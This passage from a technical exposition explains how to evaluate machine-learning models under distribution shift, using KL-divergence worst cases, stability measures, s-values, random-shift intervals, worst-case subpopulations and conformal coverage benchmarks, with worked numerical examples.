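As with reweighting, the calibrated ball only has to contain some distribution with the right average loss, and it usually doesn't contain $P_0$. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) presents this approach alongside the more direct one of choosing a radius large enough that the ball contains $P_0$.

The direct approach needs a very large amount of data when there are many inputs. If $n$ points are scattered through a $d$-dimensional region, a typical place in the region is about $n^{-1/d}$ from the nearest point, and most of the probability in a continuous $P_0$ has to move at least that far to reach the sample. Halving this distance takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much for ten inputs, whereas halving the calibrated radius takes four times as much for any number of inputs.

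Some of Bai and colleagues' results give a lower bound on accuracy for new images by using a ball that contains the true distribution with high probability. The probability that the bound fails is of order $\exp(-Kn\epsilon^d)$, where $n$ is the number of images, $d$ is the number of pixel values per image, $\epsilon$ sets the radius, and $K$ is a constant. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and even $0.9^{3072}$ is below $10^{-140}$. Unless $K$ is astronomically large, no realistic number of images would make the guarantee informative at a radius small enough for a first-order formula.

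For a single model or a limited class of models, there are finite-sample results that avoid covering the whole distribution. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, keep the radius fixed as the data accumulate. They compare the lowest worst-case loss over a class of models in a ball around $\hat P_n$ with the same quantity in a ball around $P_0$. If losses lie between 0 and $b$, the probability that one exceeds the other by more than $2D_n+\epsilon$ is at most

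$$\exp\left(-\frac{2n\epsilon^2}{b^2}\right),$$

where $D_n$ measures the complexity of the class of models and, under suitable conditions, goes to zero as $n$ grows. With $b=1$ and 10,000 cases, $\epsilon=0.012$ gives a probability of about 5%.

The worst case over a ball of fixed radius is the right quantity when the ball represents real changes to the inputs, such as deliberate tampering. The sampling error is then in the estimate of how much those changes could worsen performance. The worst case does not give a confidence interval for performance under $P_0$, because the radius doesn't shrink as data accumulates and the worst case stays above $\mu$.

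Birrell and Shen also allow the adversary to reweight the cases first and then move them, with one budget for the two costs. If reweighting costs its KL divergence and moving costs its mean squared distance, the first-order arguments above combine easily. Spending $\eta_1$ on reweighting and $\eta_2$ on moving raises the average loss by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\eta_1}+\Gamma\sqrt{\eta_2}$. The most harmful way to divide a total budget of $\eta$ gives

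$$\mu+\sqrt{2\sigma^2+\Gamma^2}\,\sqrt\eta.$$

The adversary makes more use of whichever kind of shift hurts the model's performance more. With $\sigma=0.3$ and $\Gamma=0.4$, the coefficient is 0.58 with both kinds of shift, compared with 0.42 for reweighting alone and 0.40 for moving data points alone.

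## When the deployment distribution differs from the test distribution

More test cases shrink the ordinary confidence interval towards the true error rate under $P_0$, but they don't reduce the effect of a shift at deployment. An analyst who expects a shift of limited size needs an interval that allows for both sampling error and the shift.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, give a simple example. The observations are normal with standard deviation 1, and the deployment distribution lies within a KL divergence of $\eta$ from the one that produced them. The interval for the deployment mean is

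$$\bar x\pm\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{2\eta}\right).$$

Only the first term, which accounts for sampling error, vanishes as $n$ grows. In 95% of samples, this interval contains the mean for every distribution in the ball. Its coverage for any single deployment distribution in the ball is higher. When the shift term is much larger than the sampling term, that coverage is about 97.5% or more, because only a sampling error in one direction can then make the interval miss the mean.

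In the running example, the worst-case error rate at $\eta=0.005$ is 13.1%, but that figure comes from an estimated error rate of 10% and inherits its sampling error. The delta method gives the size of that error. The worst case equals $(\psi(\beta)+\eta)/\beta$ at the tilt $\beta^*$ that minimizes this expression, so a small change in the tilt has no first-order effect, and only the change in $\psi$ matters. The influence of a case $x$ on the worst case is therefore

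$$\frac{L^*(x)-1}{\beta^*},$$

where $L^*$ is the worst-case likelihood ratio. This is 1.02 for an error and −0.11 for a correct answer, which gives a standard deviation of 0.34 and, with 1,000 cases, a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The ordinary standard error is 0.95 points. The worst case is more uncertain because a higher error rate also means a larger $\sigma$, which lets the shift do more damage.

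Doing the same for the best case gives a combined interval. In each row below, the observed error rate is 10%:

| Test cases | Sampling error only | Sampling error and a shift of up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 2.1% to 19.8% |
| 1,000 | 8.1% to 11.9% | 5.5% to 15.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 6.6% to 13.8% |
| 100,000 | 9.8% to 10.2% | 7.0% to 13.3% |
| No limit | 10% | 7.1% to 13.1% |

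The second interval combines a radius of 0.00192 for sampling, with 1,000 cases, and a radius of 0.005 for the shift. Their effects on the error rate add, and each effect is proportional to the square root of its radius, so we add the square roots. The combined radius is $(\sqrt{0.00192}+\sqrt{0.005})^2\approx0.013$, and the worst case at that radius is 15.2%, as in the table. Adding the radii directly would understate the upper end as 13.7%.

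The radius $\eta$ still has to come from outside the test sample. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann suggest estimating the divergence between earlier datasets, such as different experimental batches or surveys from different countries. Error rates at two sites also give a lower bound on the divergence between them. If the classifier's true error rate is 10% at one hospital and 14% at another, the KL divergence of the second hospital's distribution from the first's is at least 0.008, so a radius of 0.005 would have been too small to cover the second hospital.

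### The smallest shift that does unacceptable damage

Few people have any feeling for how large a KL divergence of 0.005 is, but a hospital may know that it can't accept an error rate above 15%. Namkoong and colleagues therefore fix a threshold $y$ for the average loss and look for the smallest shift that reaches it:

$$I_y=\min_Q\big\{D(Q\,\|\,P_0):E_Q[h]\ge y\big\}.$$

They call this the stability of the system, and cite a similar old argument about smoking and lung cancer. Researchers worked out how strong an unrecorded cause, such as a hormone, would have to be to explain the association, and found that strength unrealistic.

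For small shifts, the formula for the worst case already contains the answer. Setting $y=\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\eta}$ and solving for $\eta$ gives

$$I_y\approx\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

In the running example, the approximation gives 0.0139 at a threshold of 15%, and the exact stability is 0.0122. An exponentially distributed loss with mean 1 lets us check the approximation further from the mean, because Namkoong and colleagues give a closed form for its stability, $I_y=y-1-\log y$. Writing $y=1+u$ and expanding the logarithm gives $u^2/2-u^3/3+\cdots$. The leading term is the approximation, since the mean and standard deviation are both 1.

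| Threshold $y$ | Exact stability | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0047 | 0.0050 |
| 1.5 | 0.095 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.00 |

For a loss with a long right tail, the approximation overestimates the system's stability, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. At twice the average loss, the estimate is already more than 50% too high.

Comparing two models at the same threshold doesn't require choosing a radius. Deciding whether a single model is stable enough is harder because it again depends on outside information. A stability of 0.0122 is reassuring only if shifts of that size are rare where the hospital will use the classifier.

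### Estimating stability

The tilting argument from earlier gives $D(Q\,\|\,P_0)\ge\beta y-\psi(\beta)$ for every positive $\beta$ and every $Q$ whose average loss is at least $y$. The best such lower limit is the stability itself:

$$I_y=\max_\beta\big\{\beta y-\log E_{P_0}[e^{\beta h}]\big\}.$$

Namkoong and colleagues replace the expectation with the sample average of $e^{\beta h}$. They then use binary search to find the only unknown, $\beta$, such that the tilted sample has an average loss of $y$.

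The estimate can be noisy. Its standard error is the standard deviation of $L^*$ divided by $\sqrt n$. For the 15% threshold with 1,000 cases this is 0.0053, so an approximate 95% interval for the stability runs from 0.002 to 0.023. If no observed loss is as high as $y$, the estimate is infinite, so the model with no errors in 20 cases would appear perfectly stable.

For unbounded losses, a distant threshold also slows the rate at which the error shrinks. With the exponential loss of mean 1, the required tilt is $\beta=1-1/y$. The variance of $e^{\beta h}$ is finite only when $2\beta<1$, so $y$ must be less than twice the mean. For larger $y$, a few of the largest losses dominate the sample average, and it converges more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

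Namkoong and colleagues prove this for a class of distributions with tails like this one. Up to logarithmic factors, the typical error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ when $y<2\alpha$ and like $n^{-\alpha/y}$ when $y$ is larger, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0.5 and 1 that controls how strong a tilt the class can require. With $\alpha$ close to 1 and a threshold of four times the mean, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data instead of four times. They also prove that no other estimator has a better rate over the whole class, by constructing two distributions that have different stabilities but differ only far out in the tail, which makes them hard to distinguish from a sample of size $n$.

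Those results assume that the tail decays at the same rate throughout the class. If that rate can vary even slightly, no estimator's error can shrink faster than $1/\log n$, which is too slow to be useful. None of this affects how fast estimates converge for error rates and other bounded losses, because $e^{\beta h}$ then always has finite variance.

### Queues and health surveys

Namkoong and colleagues tried the measure on three ways of scheduling jobs on a single server, where the cost of a delay grows with the square of its length. The three were first come, first served; a simple index rule, which picks the job whose delay is currently most costly, allowing for how quickly the server can finish it; and a neural network trained on the simulator by reinforcement learning. The neural network had the lowest average cost, at 1,869, compared with 1,904 for the index rule and 2,337 for first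 come, first served. But with a threshold of about twice the network's average cost, the index rule was slightly more stable than the network, at 0.236 against 0.225, and first come, first served was much less stable, at 0.108.

In simulations of five specific shifts, including sudden surges in arrivals and gradually slowing service, the index rule held up better than the neural network. The gap in stability was small at the chosen threshold but widened at higher ones.

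The study of healthcare use by Namkoong and colleagues, mentioned earlier, involved real changes over time. The task was to predict whether a low-income American had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks, using 396 variables from the National Health Interview Survey. They trained the random forest, the gradient-boosted trees (LightGBM) and a logistic regression on the 2015 data and tested all three on later years, up to 2018.

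The adversary could change only the joint distribution of ten core variables, including education, employment and the number of home visits by health professionals. It could not reweight people by whether the model's predictions for them were wrong. The relevant loss is therefore the average error rate among people with the same values of those variables. This average isn't observed, so another machine-learning model has to estimate it.

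For the day and night photographs described earlier, raising the error rate from 10% to 12% takes a divergence of 0.0021 if any reweighting is possible, but 0.018 if only the share of night photographs can change.

With a threshold of 44.1%, about three times LightGBM's test error, the results were:

| Model | Test error, 2015 | Stability | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.638 | Much worse |
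| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | Roughly stable |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | Roughly stable |

LightGBM had the lowest test error but was the least stable model, and it was the one that deteriorated. It remained the least stable at thresholds from 28% to 50%. A measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off for a positive prediction also fell, so the choice of cut-off doesn't fully explain the decline. Namkoong and colleagues traced the problem to LightGBM's excessive reliance on the home visits, whose distribution changed a lot over the years.

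The measure did less well on the other two models. It rated logistic regression far above the random forest, and scored the random forest much closer to LightGBM, yet logistic regression and the random forest performed similarly in later years. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. It is encouraging that the measure picked out the worst model, but with only three models and one survey, this could easily have happened by chance.

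### The s-value

Suyash Gupta and Dominik Rothenhäusler proposed a closely related measure for statistical findings. Their question is how large a shift would reverse the sign of an estimate. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann define the s-value as

$$s=\exp\Big(-\min_Q D(Q\,\|\,P_0)\Big),$$

where the minimum is over distributions that change the sign. A value near 0 means that only a large shift would reverse the finding, and a value near 1 means that a tiny one would. Applied to the sign of $\mu-y$, it is just $e^{-I_y}$.

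One use is to check the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose classifier A alone is wrong on 4% of cases, B alone is wrong on 6%, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. A's error rate is two percentage points lower. For the average of a quantity $X$, the s-value is the lowest value of $E_{P_0}[e^{\lambda X}]$ over $\lambda$. With $X$ as the difference between the two losses, this is

$$0.90+2\sqrt{0.04\times0.06}=0.998,$$

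which corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.002. Very little reweighting would put B ahead, and a larger test set would not change that.

For estimates that aren't averages, such as regression coefficients, the method replaces $X$ with the estimate plus its influence function. This linear approximation can be unreliable if reversing the estimate's sign takes a large distribution shift.

Almost any finding looks fragile under arbitrary reweighting, so Gupta and Rothenhäusler also restrict the shift to the distribution of a chosen variable $E$ and keep everything else fixed given $E$. The average of the influence function at each value of $E$ then replaces the influence function itself. In a regression of national savings rates, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann estimated that the coefficient for the share of the population under 15 would stay below −0.2 if the distribution of disposable income shifted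 by a KL divergence of up to 0.5. If a linear regression model is correct, changing only the distribution of its inputs can't change its coefficients, so the s-value for a non-zero coefficient is 0 under such shifts.

### Shifts that are random instead of adversarial

A worst-case shift raises the probability of exactly the cases the model gets wrong. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Calibrated inference*, argue that many errors in data collection do not shift the distribution in this systematic way. They assume that the analyst's data come from a randomly perturbed version of the target distribution.

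To construct it, divide the target distribution into $m$ bins of equal probability and multiply the probability of each bin by an independent random weight $W$, then rescale so that the total is one. The weights don't depend on the loss, so high-loss and low-loss bins are equally likely to gain. If $v$ is the variance of $W$ divided by its squared mean, the random shift changes the average loss by an amount with variance of about $v\sigma^2/m$. Adding the sampling error gives a total variance of

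$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{v\sigma^2}{m}=\frac{\delta^2\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \delta^2=1+\frac{n}{m}\,v.$$

The ordinary interval should therefore be $\delta$ times as wide. If the shift stays the same size as $n$ grows, $\delta$ grows too, and the half-width approaches $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{v/m}$ instead of zero. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove their results only for shifts that shrink at the same rate as the sampling error. They expect the method to be useful for shifts of fixed size as well, but do not prove this.

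A random shift typically changes the average loss much less than a worst-case shift with the same divergence. The random shift's proportional changes in probability have a mean square of about $v$, so for small $v$ its KL divergence is about $v/2$. The worst shift of that size moves the average loss by about $\sigma\sqrt v$, while the random one typically moves it by $\sigma\sqrt{v/m}$, a factor of $\sqrt m$ less. With 1,000 bins and a divergence of 0.005, the classifier's error rate would typically change by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 3 points in the worst case.

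#### Estimating the size of the shift

The factor $\delta$ is the same for every average computed from the data, whatever the loss. Jeong and Rothenhäusler show that this follows from a symmetry assumption, roughly that events with the same probability undergo similar perturbations. The analyst can therefore estimate $\delta$ from other averages and apply it to the error rate.

One way to estimate $\delta$ is to use known averages from the target population. Suppose a hospital knows the averages of five characteristics of its future patients, such as age. The test sample's averages differ from these by 3, −2, 2, −1 and 1.4 standard errors. Without any shift, the squares of these numbers should average about 1, but here they average 4, so the estimate of $\delta$ is 2. The interval for the error rate widens from 8.1%–11.9% to 6.3%–13.7%. Five characteristics give only a rough estimate of $\delta$.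 If they are uncorrelated with each other and with the loss, we can account for the roughness by using Student's $t$ distribution, which replaces 1.96 with 2.57 and widens the interval to 5.1%–14.9%.

The other way needs several estimates that would agree if there were no sampling error and no shift. Call them $\hat\theta_1,\dots,\hat\theta_K$, with uncorrelated influence functions. Combine them into a weighted average $\hat\theta_W$, using weights $a_k$ that are inversely proportional to their variances and add up to 1. The interval is

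$$\hat\theta_W\pm t_{K-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma_{\text{bet}}}{\sqrt{K-1}},\qquad \hat\sigma_{\text{bet}}^2=\sum_k a_k(\hat\theta_k-\hat\theta_W)^2,$$

where $t_{K-1}$ is the 97.5% point of Student's $t$ distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. There is no need to estimate $\delta$ separately, since a larger shift also spreads the estimates further apart.

Suppose the 1,000 cases come in five batches of 200, and the analyst has good reason to think that the error rate in the target population is the same for each kind of batch. The observed rates are 6%, 13%, 8%, 15% and 8%. Assuming equal variances, $\hat\sigma_{\text{bet}}$ is 3.4 percentage points, the multiplier is 2.78, and the interval runs from 5.3% to 14.7%. If the batches would have different error rates even in the target population, the interval is wider than necessary.

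#### Is the random-shift assumption realistic?

Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested coverage on simulated data with 200 to 1,000 observations and eight regression estimates of the same effect. The widened intervals covered the true effect much more often than the ordinary ones, especially when the shift was large compared with the sampling error. But the simulated shifts came from random-shift models like those the method assumes. Jeong and Rothenhäusler also used real records of 649 Portuguese students to rank seven factors by their effect on grades. They repeatedly split the data into random halves and checked whether the same factor ranked first in both. It did in 21% of splits when they combined ten regressions, compared with 10% when they used a single regression chosen at random. The combined ranking was more stable, but random halves of one dataset don't differ by a real shift, so the experiment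 can't show whether the intervals would cover the true effect after a real shift.

The method can miss a shift because it infers the shift from disagreements the analyst can already see. If the factory replaces its camera after the test, the five batches may agree perfectly with each other but all differ from the photographs the classifier will process. The estimated $\delta$ is then about 1, and the interval is no wider than before. Only the symmetry assumption justifies using disagreement among the batches to estimate how much they differ from the deployment data.

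The health survey gives some reason to doubt that assumption. LightGBM and the random forest had almost the same test error, so their losses had almost the same standard deviation, and a random shift should typically change their error rates by similar amounts. But one variable changed a lot, and the model that relied on it most had the largest increase in error. This looks more like a shift in a chosen part of the distribution than like thousands of small unrelated changes, although it isn't a formal test, since random shifts sometimes hurt one model more than another by chance.

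Jeong and Rothenhäusler accept that real shifts may affect some parts of a distribution more than others, which can make coverage too high or too low. They recommend the method for what remains after the analyst has modelled the known causes of bias. This seems right, because a worst-case calculation can cover the changes the analyst can name, such as those in home visits or lighting, and a random shift can then allow for the small ones that nobody has identified.

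### Subpopulations and clinical practice

An analyst can also set the size of the shift by choosing the size of the smallest group for which the model's performance matters. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data and whose membership depends only on chosen attributes, such as age and race. The worst-case loss is the average loss over the share $\alpha$ of people whose attributes have the highest average loss.

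When time of day is the attribute, the worst fifth of the photographs consists of all the night pictures and has an error rate of 30%. The worst half has an error rate of 15%, so if that is the highest acceptable rate, the classifier is acceptable for every subpopulation defined by time of day that makes up at least half of the data. A minimum subpopulation size is easier to explain to a hospital than a KL radius.

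With continuous attributes, nobody observes the average loss at each value, so the analyst has to predict it with another model. The paper's method works as follows:

1. Split the test data into several parts. For each part, use the others to train a model that predicts the loss from the attributes.
2. In the part held out, average the predicted losses over the worst share $\alpha$.
3. Add the average difference between actual and predicted losses in that worst group.
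4. Average the results over the parts and add 1.96 standard errors on either side.

Step 3 corrects the first-order error in the predictions. For example, if the model predicts a 25% error rate for night photographs and the true rate is 30%, this step adds the missing five points. The interval has the right coverage in large samples if the prediction errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$. This rate is slower than $1/\sqrt n$, which allows the use of flexible machine-learning models. Smaller subpopulations need more data because the standard error grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

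Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, hold the distribution of some variables fixed and let the distribution of others change given the fixed ones. They studied a random forest that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and asked how well it would perform if doctors ordered a lab test for different patients while the mix of ages and diseases stayed the same. Like the parametric robustness sets described earlier, this method isolates one cause of change, but the limit on the size of the shift is again a share of the sample.

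A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but a test-ordering rate of 23%, compared with the first hospital's 11%. In the worst-case calculation, the subsample with a 23% ordering rate was 39% of the original data. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was slightly lower than at the first, but close to the estimate for that subsample and well within its 95% interval. The method predicted the effect of this real deployment shift well, but it took the size of the shift from the second hospital's own ordering rate, and the evidence comes from only one deployment hospital.

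Li and colleagues argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator doesn't properly correct for errors in an estimated quantile, the cut-off that separates the worst cases from the rest, and that the proof of the interval's coverage is wrong. The estimator may still be sound even if the proof is not, because the true cut-off minimizes the expression for the worst-case loss, so a small error in estimating it has no first-order effect, and the correction term removes the first-order error in the predicted losses. It would be wise to check the intervals' coverage by simulation before relying on them.

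### What happens to coverage after a real shift

The largest recent test, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026), compared 12 methods of putting a 95% interval around each individual prediction, such as the strength of one concrete mix. These intervals have to allow for the variation between single outcomes, unlike those in the earlier sections, which are all for an average.

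The benchmark covers seven engineering datasets. In its hardest setting, models are trained on one range of conditions and tested outside it, such as on concrete older than any in the training data or on a power plant in hotter weather. Four of the methods use conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out cases and guarantees coverage if new cases come from the same distribution. Without a shift, these four covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under the hard shifts, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval.

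The twelfth method reweights the held-out cases to resemble the new ones and gives no interval when too few are similar. It gave none for 85% of the hard-shift cases. On the concrete data, it gave intervals for only 3% of the hard-shift cases, and just 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

These intervals are for individual predictions, but the share that miss the outcome is an average loss, so the shift can be compared with the radii above. Averaged over the datasets, one conformal method missed 4% of outcomes before the shift and 52% after it. A change that large requires a KL divergence of at least 1.0, 200 times the radius of 0.005 in the running example. For the five datasets where the new conditions lie entirely outside the old range, the divergence between the full distributions is infinite, so no interval based on reweighting the original test cases could have accounted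 for those failures.

A less severe shift appeared in readings from a low-cost air-quality sensor in an Italian city, with models trained on data from before December 2004 and tested on the following months. In one run, a conformal method's monthly coverage from December to March was between 86% and 93%, while a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model for smooth functions) covered only 69% to 74%. Both had covered close to 95% of held-out hours from before December, so the difference was not visible there. Tuning on the original data didn't help under hard shift either. Across methods and datasets, how much tuning improved results on the original data had almost no correlation (0.04) with how much it improved them after the shift.

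The best protection is to get some information from the deployment distribution. Labels are often unavailable there, but inputs may be available. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's average performance from its confidence on unlabelled deployment cases. For example, if a classifier gives its chosen labels an average probability of 88%, its estimated accuracy is 88%. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the paper's tool, MOVAL, first adjusts the probabilities on labelled validation data until estimated and actual performance agree for each class.

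In experiments on six tasks with 6,572 test settings, MOVAL reduced the error in estimated performance relative to the best earlier methods by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for outlining objects in images. It can detect a shift that makes the model less confident. But its adjustment comes from the original distribution, so if a new camera makes the classifier wrong more often but no less confident, the estimated accuracy will be too high. Even a modest number of labelled deployment cases would reveal this overestimate, and if they are a random sample, the ordinary interval around their error rate has its usual coverage for the deployment distribution.
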